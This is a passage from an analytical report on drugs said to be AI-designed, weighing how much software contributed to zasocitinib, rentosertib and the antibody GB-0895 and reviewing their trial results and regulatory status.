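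Within three months the team had several cores that bound JH2 at picomolar strength, meaning that less than a billionth of a mole per litre is enough to occupy half of the enzyme. The team then refined them in rounds, using quick models of properties such as permeability to remove poor ideas and FEP+ to predict how tightly the rest would bind, then reviewing the results together. They had their candidate less than two years after the switch. In the abstract of their 2023 paper on the work, Leit and colleagues credit "computational physics-based predictions" with helping to optimise the molecule. The abstract appears in RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279*, an entry in the public archive of protein structures.

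Machine learning's contribution is harder to determine. Neither the abstract nor Schrödinger's account mentions it. But AIAIAI.FYI, drawing on an article in the trade publication PharmaVoice, reports that Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, over three times the number in the JH1 campaign. How Nimbus used machine learning is unconfirmed. A common way to assess so many compounds is to simulate some of them, train a model on the results, and use it to score the rest. Learned models could also have done some of the quick filtering, since software that estimates permeability often relies on them.

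Nimbus took two years to get from a new site to a candidate, less than the four to five years that IntuitionLabs gives for early work without AI. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the longer one includes choosing a target and testing the candidate in animals. When the two years began, Nimbus already had a proven target, a published competitor and years of its own work on the same enzyme.

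### Takeda's $4 billion purchase

In November 2022, two months after the FDA approved Sotyktu, Nimbus announced that its drug had succeeded in a Phase 2b trial, a mid-stage study that helps a company choose a dose. The announcement included no figures to support the company's claim that the drug could be the best of its kind. But Takeda had seen the data, and in December it agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for the Nimbus subsidiary that owned the drug, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect*. The upfront sum was one of the largest in recent years for a single drug. Takeda would owe another $2 billion if the drug reached certain milestones, according to Timmerman Report's *Computation, Chemistry & Culture For Drug Discovery* (2026). Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research and development, later said that Takeda had outcompeted "almost every biopharmaceutical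 company" for the deal.

The price Takeda paid is better evidence of what good Phase 2 data are worth than of what AI-designed drugs are worth, especially since the FDA had just approved another drug with the same target. After 12 weeks in the Phase 2b trial, up to 32.7% of patients on the drug had completely clear skin, compared with none on placebo, according to Dermatology Times. Most programmes that reach Phase 2 fail there. Zasocitinib had already passed it, so Takeda was taking on much less risk than an investor in a newly designed molecule.

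### The LATITUDE trials

Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials, LATITUDE PsO 3001 and 3002, in 21 countries. The first enrolled 693 adults with moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis, and the second enrolled 1,108. Both trials randomly assigned patients to zasocitinib, placebo or apremilast, an older pill that Amgen sells as Otezla, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking.

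Doctors rated patients' psoriasis on two scales. The static Physician Global Assessment (sPGA) is an overall rating, where 0 means clear skin and 1 means almost clear. The Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI) combines how much skin the disease covers with how red, thick and scaly the plaques are. PASI 75 means a patient's score has improved by at least 75% since the start of the trial, and PASI 100 means no psoriasis remains. The main endpoints were the share of patients who reached sPGA 0 or 1 and the share who reached PASI 75 after 16 weeks, each compared with placebo.

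The table gives results at week 16, with trial 3001 first and trial 3002 second in each cell.

| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin (sPGA 0 or 1) | 71.4%, 69.2% | 32.1%, 29.7% | 10.7%, 12.6% |
| At least 90% improvement (PASI 90) | 61.3%, 51.9% | 16.8%, 15.9% | 5.0%, 4.0% |
| Clear skin (sPGA 0) | 39.9%, 33.7% | 8.0%, 6.5% | 0.7%, 1.4% |
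| Complete clearance (PASI 100) | 33.4%, 25.2% | 2.9%, 4.3% | 0.7%, 1.1% |

These differences are large, and the two trials' results are too similar for chance to be a plausible explanation. In trial 3002, 16.8% of patients on zasocitinib had already reached PASI 75 by week 4, compared with 4.3% on placebo. Among patients who had responded well by week 40 and stayed on the drug, more than 90% still had that response at week 60.

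The safety results were mostly good. Through week 16, 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had an adverse event, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on apremilast. The most common were upper respiratory infections, acne and colds. Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated and reports no new safety signals, but serious adverse events occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, compared with less than 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. An adverse event is anything harmful that happens during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it, so the FDA's reviewers will have to look at the individual cases. The trials were also too small to rule out rare harms, including the clots and cancers that worry doctors about JAK inhibitors.

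### LATITUDE Atlas: two drugs, one target

Apremilast is fairly easy to beat. In the Phase 3 trial LATITUDE Atlas, Takeda compared zasocitinib with a harder drug to beat, deucravacitinib. That drug, made by Bristol Myers Squibb, binds the same part of the same enzyme. The trial enrolled 606 people, who took either 30 mg of zasocitinib or 6 mg of deucravacitinib once a day for 16 weeks, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head*. The trial used an unusually strict main endpoint, PASI 100.

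Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, according to data Takeda presented at a dermatology congress in Vienna in September 2026. Some reports give the lower figure of 35% because Takeda said only "more than 35%" when it first announced the results in June. For every four or five patients who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib, about one more had completely clear skin. Zasocitinib also did better on all the key secondary endpoints, and the difference in complete clearance began to show by week 8.

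Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, gave two explanations in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). The first is that zasocitinib is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the other JAK enzymes, compared with about 87 times for deucravacitinib. The second is that zasocitinib blocks IL-23 signalling for 24 hours, and deucravacitinib for just under five. The two are probably connected. Nimbus had long argued that doctors could safely give higher doses of a more selective molecule, and a high enough dose can keep the enzyme blocked until the next pill.

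The selectivity figure comes from laboratory tests in which Takeda tested zasocitinib alongside deucravacitinib and three approved JAK inhibitors. Some reports misstate what it means. BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* describes the drug's targeting as "1.7 million times" more selective than that of other psoriasis drugs. Takeda's figure is a comparison of zasocitinib's effect on TYK2 with its effect on the other JAK enzymes, not of zasocitinib with its competitors.

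Atlas is some of the best evidence so far that good molecular design can matter to patients. Most drug comparisons involve different targets as well as different molecules. These two drugs bind the same site on the same target, so the better result must come from the molecule and its dose. Simulation does not deserve all the credit, because Nimbus could also study Bristol Myers Squibb's published compounds and try to improve on them.

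A better molecule may still not sell well. Sotyktu brought in $291 million in 2025, well short of what Bristol Myers Squibb had hoped for at its launch. Some analysts predict that zasocitinib's sales could eventually reach $5 billion a year, but only if the FDA also approves it for other diseases. Takeda is running Phase 3 trials in psoriatic arthritis and Phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis and two skin conditions.

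### The FDA's review

Takeda announced on 14 September 2026 that the FDA had accepted its application for zasocitinib and given it a priority review. The decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Under a standard review, it would have been due around July. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. When AIAIAI.FYI checked on 18 November 2026, the FDA had not decided.

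Neither pharmaphorum nor AIAIAI.FYI gives a reason for the priority review. The obvious reason is that Takeda had shown a clear improvement over an approved treatment, which is close to the FDA's standard for priority review. A company can also get one by redeeming a voucher, which it can earn from the FDA by developing certain other drugs or buy from another company. Unless Takeda or the FDA explains, the priority review is only weak evidence of what the agency thinks of the drug.

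Approval looks likely. By Citeline's figures, 92% of programmes that reach this stage succeed, and few of them have, as zasocitinib does, two large placebo-controlled trials and better results than a competitor. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote after the first Phase 3 results that the drug's efficacy and safety "de-risk regulatory approval". The serious adverse events are the most visible open question, and the FDA sometimes rejects a good drug because of problems at a factory.

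### Is it an AI drug?

Of the companies involved, Takeda is the most willing to credit AI for zasocitinib. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Graham Heap, who leads the programme, said the drug's tight binding to TYK2 was roughly what Takeda expected "based on the AI design features". In another interview, he said AI lets researchers "massively increase the throughput" of compounds they design and screen. Parts of the trade press have gone further, with BioSpace calling zasocitinib "an AI-designed molecule" without qualification.

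In its account of the project, Schrödinger, which supplied the software for much of the work, credits "physics-based" methods throughout and never uses the term AI.

Nimbus's position is somewhere in between. Its chief executive, Abbas Kazimi, told BioTuesdays that the company bases its design decisions on physics-based simulation and has improved the process by "layering AI and machine learning" into it. He was describing how Nimbus works now, and that may not fit a project that began in 2016. In September 2026, Peter Tummino, the company's president of research and development, rejected the label "first AI-approved drug" for zasocitinib, a molecule that dates from 2020, calling it "not the term I would use" in remarks to PharmaVoice quoted by AIAIAI.FYI. In a 2025 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he had raised the problem of how people define achievement for AI in drug discovery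 and argued that its real advantage is to make scientists more capable.

All three have commercial reasons for their choice of words. Takeda is presenting a new pill to dermatologists, and AI makes it sound advanced. Schrödinger sells physics-based software and wants buyers to know it works. Tummino's remark deserves the most weight, because a small biotech company would gain a lot from having discovered the first AI-designed drug, and Tummino turned the title down.

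There is still a reasonable case for the label. Chemists used software to evaluate thousands of molecules before making any, and its predictions were good enough that most of the few they made were worth testing. Machine learning played some part in this. Many companies widely considered AI drug developers use the same mix of simulation and learned models, so a rule that excluded zasocitinib might also exclude some of their drugs. Patients also have no reason to care whether the software used to find their medicine learned from data or calculated physical forces.

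The case against calling zasocitinib "AI-designed" is stronger if the term is defined narrowly. By its designers' own accounts, simulation and chemists did most of the optimising. The team chose the starting compound from a catalogue, partly because it resembled a competitor's. AI had no part in choosing the target either, though that matters only for the wider label "AI-discovered". Zasocitinib can accurately be called "computer-designed", but calling it "AI-designed" would need better evidence that machine learning made a large difference, such as a record of which compounds the team would have missed without it.

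If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, it will probably appear in many headlines and on some trackers as the first approved AI-designed drug. Approval would be good evidence that computation can help chemists make a better drug for a known target, which is a fairly narrow claim. It would have little bearing on Amodei's larger forecast, which depends on new targets. A refusal would be weak evidence against either claim, particularly if the FDA objected to the manufacturing. Approval of rentosertib, a lung drug for which AI both chose the target and generated the molecule, would be a much less disputable first, but the main results of its Phase 3 trial are not due until 2029.

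## Rentosertib: a lung drug with an AI-chosen target and an AI-generated molecule

Rentosertib, a pill for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is years further from approval than zasocitinib, but it has a much better claim to be an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine's software gave the drug's target its top ranking, then generated molecules to act on it. If rentosertib works, that will be some evidence that AI can choose good targets, which zasocitinib's success would not be. So far, the evidence that rentosertib helps patients comes from one trial of 71 people.

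### The disease and how doctors measure it

Fibrosis is scarring, and "idiopathic" means that doctors do not know the cause. In IPF, cells called fibroblasts multiply in the lungs and produce too much of the fibrous material that normally holds tissue together, so the lungs stiffen and take in less air. The disease is most common in people over 60. Without treatment, median survival is two to three years, though some patients decline much faster than others, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). That Nature Biotechnology paper is Insilico's main account of how it found the drug.

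Doctors usually track IPF by forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. In a healthy adult it is roughly three to five litres. The result depends on the patient's effort, and the usual standard allows the two best attempts in one session to differ by up to 150 ml. A trial therefore needs many patients to distinguish an average change of 50 or 100 ml from variation in the measurements.

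The FDA approved two drugs for IPF in 2014, nintedanib (sold as Ofev) and pirfenidone (Esbriet). They slow the loss of lung function but usually don't stop it. In one large trial, lung function still worsened in 70% of patients who took Ofev for a year, and in a trial of Esbriet it worsened in 77%, according to Fierce Biotech's *Taking on pharma giants, Endeavor links IPF drug to improved lung function*. The FDA approved a third drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. MIMS's *Nerandomilast may slow lung function decline in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports that in its Phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients, FVC fell over 52 weeks by 115 ml at the higher dose and by about 184 ml on placebo, a difference of about 69 ml.

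### How the software arrived at TNIK

Insilico started the project in 2019 with PandaOmics, its software for finding targets. The team supplied 15 public datasets on IPF, 11 from lung tissue and four from blood. Some of the scores PandaOmics gave genes reflected how their activity differed in diseased tissue. Others reflected how closely a gene was connected, in maps of protein interactions, to genes with a known role in the disease. The software also searched papers, patents, grant applications and trial records to estimate how strong the existing evidence for a gene was and how new it would be as a target.

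People then narrowed the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes that drug makers know how to block, and turned on filters for novelty and for whether a small molecule could plausibly act on the protein. An enzyme called TNIK ranked first in the top five. Insilico's article about the project, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, mentions a longer list of 20 targets to validate, from which the team chose TNIK for thorough study.

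To check the ranking method, Insilico trained it on data published before a certain date and looked at whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. This is a sensible test of how well the software predicts the industry's interests, but it is weaker evidence that the targets are good, since most drugs developed against new targets fail.

Before the software chose TNIK, scientists had linked it to several of the signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, including TGF-β, a major cause of fibroblasts turning into scar-forming cells. In 2014 one group reported that a TNIK inhibitor weakened an effect of TGF-β in lung cancer cells, and another group later developed a potent inhibitor as a possible cancer drug. A specialist could have connected TNIK to IPF from this literature, but Ren and colleagues report that nobody had studied it as a treatment target in the disease, so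 the software deserves some credit for the choice.

### How the software generated the molecule

The team designed the molecule with Chemistry42, Insilico's generative chemistry software. Other scientists had already published three-dimensional structures of TNIK. Insilico's researchers chose to target the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP. They required each molecule to form a hydrogen bond with a particular point in the pocket and to have a water-repelling part that reached into a cavity at the back. They hoped that reaching into this cavity would make the drug more selective, because the cavity varies more between kinases than the rest of the pocket does.

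Thirty generative models then proposed structures in parallel. Chemistry42 scored each structure on how well it fitted the pocket and met the two requirements, and penalised molecules that had unsuitable properties or would be too hard to make. The models shared their structures and scores as they ran, so a promising design from one could influence the others. Scientists gave feedback on the results, and chemists selected some of the compounds.

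The first compounds bound TNIK tightly but would have been poor medicines. They barely dissolved, liver enzymes broke them down quickly, and they blocked enzymes that the body uses to clear other drugs. Further design and testing dealt with these problems and led to INS018_055, which Insilico later named rentosertib. Ren and colleagues do not say how many compounds the chemists made. Insilico has said elsewhere that it typically makes and tests 60 to 200 per programme.

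| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Scored and ranked genes | Supplied the data, limited the search to kinases, set the filters, chose TNIK for laboratory work |
| Generating molecules | Proposed and scored structures | Chose the binding site, set the two requirements, gave feedback, made the compounds |
| Improving the molecule | Helped redesign it | Found the faults in laboratory tests and decided what to fix |
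| Testing the candidate | Minor role | Ran the cell, animal and human studies |

People clearly did a great deal of the work on rentosertib. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, another Insilico article, describes the software as an aid to the company's chemists and biologists, and the company says it toned down the AI part of the 2024 paper at the reviewers' request. Rentosertib still easily meets the definition of an AI-designed drug, because generative models proposed the structures that led to it, whereas the starting point for zasocitinib came from a catalogue.

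It took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK to naming a candidate in February 2021, compared with the usual four to five years for all early work, including animal safety tests. Insilico gave the first human volunteers a tiny dose in November 2021 and started a 78-person Phase 1 trial in New Zealand in February 2022. In that trial and a second one in China, nearly all side effects were mild.

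### What the laboratory results say about the target

In mice whose lungs researchers had scarred with the chemical bleomycin, rentosertib shrank the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than 75% at higher doses. Its effect on the animals' breathing was similar to nintedanib's. These are good results, but drugs that did well in bleomycin mice, the standard model in this field, have often failed in patients.

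There is also some doubt about whether TNIK alone is responsible for rentosertib's effects. The team tested the drug on 430 kinases and followed up the 42 that it affected most. It blocked TNIK more strongly than any of the others, but at higher concentrations it also blocked several that help to drive fibrosis, including one of the receptors for TGF-β. Genetically reducing the amount of TNIK in cells produced changes much like the drug's, which supports TNIK as the explanation. But some of any benefit in patients could come from the other kinases, in which case the software's choice of target would deserve less of the credit for the drug's success.

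### The Phase 2a trial

The results of the first trial in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Researchers at 21 sites in China enrolled 71 people with IPF and randomly assigned them to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what, and patients could stay on their existing IPF drugs. The trial mainly tested safety. The figures in the table come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

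| Group | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The change in FVC was the result that drew attention. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval for the change, 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6 ml). An average gain is unusual in a disease where the approved drugs only slow the decline. Blood levels of several proteins associated with scarring also fell in the 60 mg group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review. Patients' ratings of their quality of life were largely inconclusive, apart from an improvement in coughing at the highest dose.

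The safety results were less encouraging. Only 12 of the 18 patients on 60 mg (67%) completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group, according to Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. Seven people in the trial stopped treatment because of liver injury or poor liver function, and four of them were also taking nintedanib. The investigators judged that serious adverse events related to treatment were rare and about equally common in all groups. But serious adverse events from any cause were clearly most common at 60 mg, affecting seven of 18 patients. The groups were small, so this excess could be chance. Liver problems would be a real obstacle if they came from combining the two drugs, because most patients in a large IPF trial are already on an approved treatment, as 78% were in the nerandomilast trial.

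### Two figures for the placebo group

Many reports give a fall of 62.3 ml for the placebo group, which Insilico announced in 2024, instead of the 20.3 ml in the later paper. The 60 mg group's gain was 98.4 ml in both, so the revision reduced the difference between the drug and placebo from about 161 ml to 119 ml.

No public explanation of the change has come to light. The final analysis may have included different patients or handled missing measurements differently. A 42 ml change in the average for 17 patients is a total of about 700 ml, which one or two people with very bad readings could account for. Both figures look plausible compared with the nerandomilast trial, where patients on placebo lost FVC at a rate of about 42 ml every 12 weeks. The paper's figure is better to use because it comes from the final analysis and was peer reviewed.

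### Why the trial cannot show that the drug works

The investigators measured FVC as a secondary outcome and did not design the trial to be large enough to settle it. The interval for the 60 mg group excludes zero, which some readers take as proof of a benefit, but it only compares those patients with their own starting point. What matters is the difference from placebo. Combining the two published intervals in the standard way gives a rough margin of error for that difference:

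√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

The difference is therefore about 119 ml, with a range from a loss of about 10 ml to a gain of about 250 ml. A benefit is more likely than not, but the trial doesn't rule out no effect. The high end of the range is also hard to believe, since it would mean that rentosertib did more than three times as much in 12 weeks as nerandomilast does in a year.

The withdrawals make the result harder to interpret. If the people who left the 60 mg group were doing worse than those who stayed, the average could overstate the drug's benefit. Statisticians can adjust for missing data, but only by making assumptions about how the missing patients fared. Patients who were not taking another antifibrotic drug gained 187.8 ml. This could mean that the other drugs interfere with rentosertib, but the figure comes from a fraction of a tiny trial and is best ignored until a larger trial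 repeats it. The investigators listed the small groups, the short follow-up and the fact that all the patients lived in China as limitations.

Other drugs have produced similar gains in short trials. Endeavor, an American biotech company, gave its drug ENV-101 or placebo to 41 people with IPF for 12 weeks. Fierce Biotech reported that FVC, as a percentage of the normal value for a person of the same age, sex and height, rose by 1.9% on the drug and fell by 1.3% on placebo.

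Roche's zinpentraxin alfa shows how a promising Phase 2 result in IPF can fail in Phase 3. In a Phase 2 trial of 117 people, FVC as a percentage of the normal value fell by 2.5 points over 28 weeks on the drug and by 4.8 points on placebo, a difference that easily reached statistical significance. Roche then enrolled 664 people in a Phase 3 trial but ended it early because an interim analysis indicated that it was very unlikely to succeed. Over 52 weeks, FVC fell by about 236 ml on the drug and 215 ml on placebo. The investigators reexamined the Phase 2 data and found that the apparent benefit came from two patients with extreme declines in the placebo group, which was about twice the size of rentosertib's. Roche kept the drug in development only for a bone marrow disease, according to GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II*.

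Bexotegrast, from Pliant Therapeutics, failed more recently. In Phase 2, 12 weeks of treatment reduced the loss of FVC, with better results at higher doses, and lung scans showed 20% less of a signal that tracks collagen, the main protein in scars. Pliant planned a follow-up trial of 1,113 people whose endpoint was the change in FVC at week 52, but stopped giving the drug in February 2025 on the advice of independent safety monitors. The European part of the trial ran from July 2024 to April 2025, according to its ctis.eu record, so no patient there could have reached week 52.

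### The Phase 3 trial

Insilico announced the start of Phase 3 on 7 July 2026 (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026), and the first patient had received a dose by 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company calls the trial, GENESIS-IPF-3, the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The claim depends on the word "generative", because zasocitinib had already been through Phase 3. The trial (NCT07687459) plans to enrol 320 patients, and its main results are due in 2029. That date would fit about two years of enrolment and a year of treatment, the same treatment length as in the nerandomilast trial.

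A trial of 320 people is fairly small for Phase 3 in this disease. If Insilico splits the patients evenly between rentosertib and placebo, treats them for a year, and sees about as much variation in FVC as in the nerandomilast trial, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in FVC of about 85 ml. The trial should therefore detect the 119 ml gap from Phase 2a if that gap is real and lasts. But if rentosertib is only as good as nerandomilast, at 69 ml, the same trial would have an almost 40% chance of missing the benefit.

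Even a clear success in GENESIS-IPF-3 might not be enough for the FDA. The agency accepts foreign trials, but it wants evidence that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022 it turned down sintilimab, a cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly whose main trial had enrolled patients only in China, and recommended a further trial in several countries. If GENESIS-IPF-3 enrols mainly in China, as the Phase 2a trial did, Insilico will probably need more data from other countries to win US approval. Chinese regulators could then approve rentosertib years before the FDA does, which would not change the number of AI-designed drugs with FDA approval.

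Insilico planned a second Phase 2a trial in the United States, with 60 patients and similar doses. Its article says that recruitment for both trials began in the summer of 2023. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, published in 2026, still described the American trial as yet to take place, and no results from it are known. Results would be useful well before 2029, both to check the FVC result from the Chinese trial and to provide more evidence about the drug's effects on the liver.

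### Insilico's other candidates

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Buntz that by June 2025 the company had named 22 candidates and taken ten into human trials. Rentosertib was the first to go from a new target to a completed Phase 2a trial. Others in early trials by then included ISM5411, for inflammatory bowel disease, and two cancer drugs that Insilico had licensed to Exelixis and to a subsidiary of the Italian company Menarini. All three act on proteins that other companies were already pursuing, so their trials mainly test Insilico's chemistry software. On 3 December 2026 the company announced the first human dose of another candidate, ISM9528, in a study that included Zhavoronkov as a healthy volunteer (Insilico Medicine, *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药， 创始人兼CEO作为健康受试者参与该探索性研究*, 2026).

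## GB-0895 and other antibodies engineered with AI

Zasocitinib and rentosertib are small molecules that patients take as pills. AI companies also design antibodies, which are proteins hundreds of times larger and are injected. The most advanced appears to be GB-0895, an asthma drug from the American company Generate:Biomedicines, which gave it to the first Phase 3 patient in January 2026.

### How designing an antibody differs from designing a pill

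The immune system makes antibodies that bind viruses, bacteria and other foreign material. Drug companies make antibodies that bind a human protein instead, often to stop it from passing on a signal. An antibody is shaped like a Y. Small loops at the tips of the two arms do most of the binding, and the stem, called the Fc region, affects how long the antibody stays in the blood. Antibodies are generally too big to enter cells, so they would not work against enzymes inside cells, such as TYK2 and TNIK. But they tend to be very selective, and one injection can last for weeks.

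Chemists have to work out how to make each new small molecule, which limits how many they can test. Antibodies are chains of amino acids, and designing one means choosing which of 20 amino acids goes in each position. The laboratory can then order DNA for many sequences at once and have cells, or extracts of cells, make the proteins. But changing just ten positions allows 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion, which is far too many to try, so software has to pick the ones worth making.

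Laboratory tests measure how tightly each antibody binds its target. They also check its developability, which includes whether the protein is stable and whether it clumps at the high concentrations needed for an injection. Animal studies give a first estimate of how long the antibody lasts in the body.

Software can improve an existing antibody or design a new one from scratch (*de novo* design). *Design of Functional Developable and Potent Antibodies Using Generative AI* (2024), a paper from the American company Absci, describes the second approach. One model predicts how an antibody would sit against the target, and another proposes sequences for the binding loops. Absci's team then screened more than a million variants against a single target in the laboratory, which suggests that they expected most of the designs to fail.

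### TSLP and the drug that already blocks it

GB-0895 binds TSLP, a signalling protein that cells lining the airways release when irritated or damaged. TSLP acts early in the inflammation that causes asthma. It triggers the release of other signals, including IL-5 and IL-13. Up to a tenth of people with asthma have the severe form, in which attacks continue despite high doses of inhaled steroids and other medicines.

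A drug that blocks TSLP, tezepelumab, is already approved for severe asthma. Amgen and AstraZeneca sell it as Tezspire, and patients inject it every four weeks. It came from mice that carry human antibody genes, according to The Antibody Society's database entry *Tezepelumab*.

Generate wants to reduce dosing to one injection every six months. In the prospectus for its share offering, Generate Biomedicines (2026) reported an analysis of more than 10,000 Americans taking existing antibodies for asthma. About half stopped within a year, and only about 20% took their drug at least 80% of the time.

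### What the software improved

GB-0895 almost certainly began as an existing antibody. Generate's prospectus says the company's software can either start from a known protein or design one from scratch, and for GB-0895 it lists only tools for "optimization". It is unclear which antibody Generate started from. GB-0895 competes with tezepelumab for an overlapping site on TSLP. This would be expected if Generate started from tezepelumab or a similar antibody, but unrelated antibodies can also bind the same site.

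The software's main achievement was tighter binding, which took two rounds of design and testing. Scientists measure binding by the dissociation constant, K<sub>D</sub>, the concentration of antibody at which half of the target is bound. In Generate's tests it was 0.106 picomolar for GB-0895 and 2.24 for tezepelumab, about a 20-fold difference. In the simplest model, the share of TSLP that an antibody occupies depends on its concentration, C:

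share occupied = C ÷ (C + K<sub>D</sub>)

An antibody that binds 20 times as tightly can occupy the same share of TSLP at a twentieth of the concentration. This matters near the end of a long gap between injections, when little of the drug is left.

Generate also made the antibody last longer, but with a method that did not come from its software. The method, called YTE, changes three amino acids in the stem so that cells recycle the antibody instead of breaking it down. Other companies had already used it in patients. GB-0895 has a half-life of about 98 days in people, so after 26 weeks (182 days) roughly 28% of the peak amount remains:

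0.5^(182/98) ≈ 0.28

Less than 1% of an ordinary antibody with a half-life of three weeks would be left.

Generate's modelling indicated that injections every six months would require both YTE and the tighter binding. The same kind of model predicted that 300 mg of GB-0895 every 26 weeks would suppress TSLP in the lungs about as well as the approved dose of tezepelumab. These predictions depend on assumptions about how much TSLP the lungs contain and how much antibody reaches them.

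The tighter binding has not yet been shown to produce a stronger effect. In laboratory tests on cells, a version of GB-0895 without YTE was about as potent as tezepelumab, and in mice with an asthma-like condition it worked about as well as an antibody with tezepelumab's sequence. Generate argues that the mouse experiment was too short to show the benefit, which is reasonable for a drug meant to last longer rather than work better at its peak. However, the case for tighter binding still rests mostly on the model.

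### Phase 1 results

Generate Biomedicines tested GB-0895 in 96 people with controlled, mild to moderate asthma. Eighty received a single injection of either placebo or 10 to 1,200 mg of GB-0895, and 16 received two injections 12 weeks apart. The company's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the most recent results.

| | GB-0895 (69 people) | Placebo (27 people) |
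|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Reaction at the injection site | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| Serious adverse event | 1 person | 2 people |

Nearly everyone had an adverse event because the researchers followed people for months and recorded every cold and headache. The investigators attributed none of the serious events to the drug. In an earlier analysis presented at a congress of lung specialists, Singh, Szenes and colleagues (2025) estimated the half-life at about 89 days, a little shorter than the current figure.

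A single injection lowered four signs of inflammation for at least six months: IL-5, IL-13, eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) and nitric oxide in the breath. Doses above 300 mg did not lower them meaningfully further, so Generate chose 300 mg for Phase 3. Only 13 people had taken a single 300 mg dose, and six had taken it twice.

The Phase 1 trial did not test whether GB-0895 prevents asthma attacks, and Generate went straight to Phase 3 without running a Phase 2 trial. It had planned Phase 1 partly to make that possible and had discussed the dose with the FDA. Skipping Phase 2 is less risky here than it would be for a drug with an unproven target, because trials of tezepelumab have already shown that blocking TSLP helps patients. The main uncertainty is whether GB-0895's effect lasts until the next injection.

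### The SOLAIRIA trials

The two Phase 3 trials, SOLAIRIA-1 and SOLAIRIA-2, have almost the same design, so the results of one can be checked against the other's. Generate plans to enrol about 786 people aged 12 to 80 in each, or roughly 1,600 in total, across more than 40 countries (Generate:Biomedicines, 2025). Participants must have had at least two attacks in the previous year that needed steroid pills or injections, despite regular treatment.

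Two-thirds of the participants in each trial, about 524 people, receive 300 mg of GB-0895 at the start and again after 26 weeks. The other 262 or so receive a placebo. Everyone stays on their usual asthma medicines. The main endpoint is the rate of asthma attacks over 52 weeks. Generate will also separately analyze results for people with fewer eosinophils, for whom most existing antibodies work less well.

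| | Tezepelumab | GB-0895 |
|---|---|---|
| How it was made | From mice with human antibody genes | By optimising an antibody with machine learning |
| K<sub>D</sub> for TSLP (lower is tighter) | 2.24 picomolar | 0.106 picomolar |
| Dose | 210 mg every 4 weeks | 300 mg every 26 weeks |
| Total dose per year | About 2,730 mg | 600 mg |
| Status in severe asthma | Approved | Phase 3 |

The American Lung Association lists SOLAIRIA-1 as running from December 2025 to 1 December 2028 (*A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents*) and SOLAIRIA-2 from 20 January 2026 to 1 January 2029. These dates may slip because Generate expects to finish enrolling by the first half of 2028 and treats each patient for a year. If the last patient joins in June 2028, the trial can't finish before mid-2029. In February 2026, the company expected its money, including the $400 million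 from its share sale, to last only into the first half of 2028, so it will need more before it has results.

GB-0895 could still reach the FDA before rentosertib, whose main Phase 3 results are due in 2029. Generate is recruiting partly in North America, so it is less likely than Insilico to need another trial for US approval. Its Phase 3 programme also casts doubt on Insilico's claim to have started the first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Generate calls its own software generative and treated its first Phase 3 patient more than five months before Insilico announced its trial. Insilico could reply that its models generated a new molecule, while Generate's improved an existing one.

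### What a success would show

If GB-0895 prevents attacks about as well as tezepelumab, patients could get the same benefit from two injections a year instead of 13. That would be good evidence that Generate can use software to make a useful antibody. The target was already proven, as it was for most AI-designed drugs that have reached this stage, so the result would not show that AI can find new targets.

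It would also be hard to tell how much of the success was due to AI, because some of it would be due to YTE. To isolate the software's contribution, a trial would have to compare GB-0895 with an antibody that has YTE but binds TSLP only as tightly as tezepelumab does. The SOLAIRIA trials compare GB-0895 only with placebo, so they can't show that it is better than tezepelumab either.

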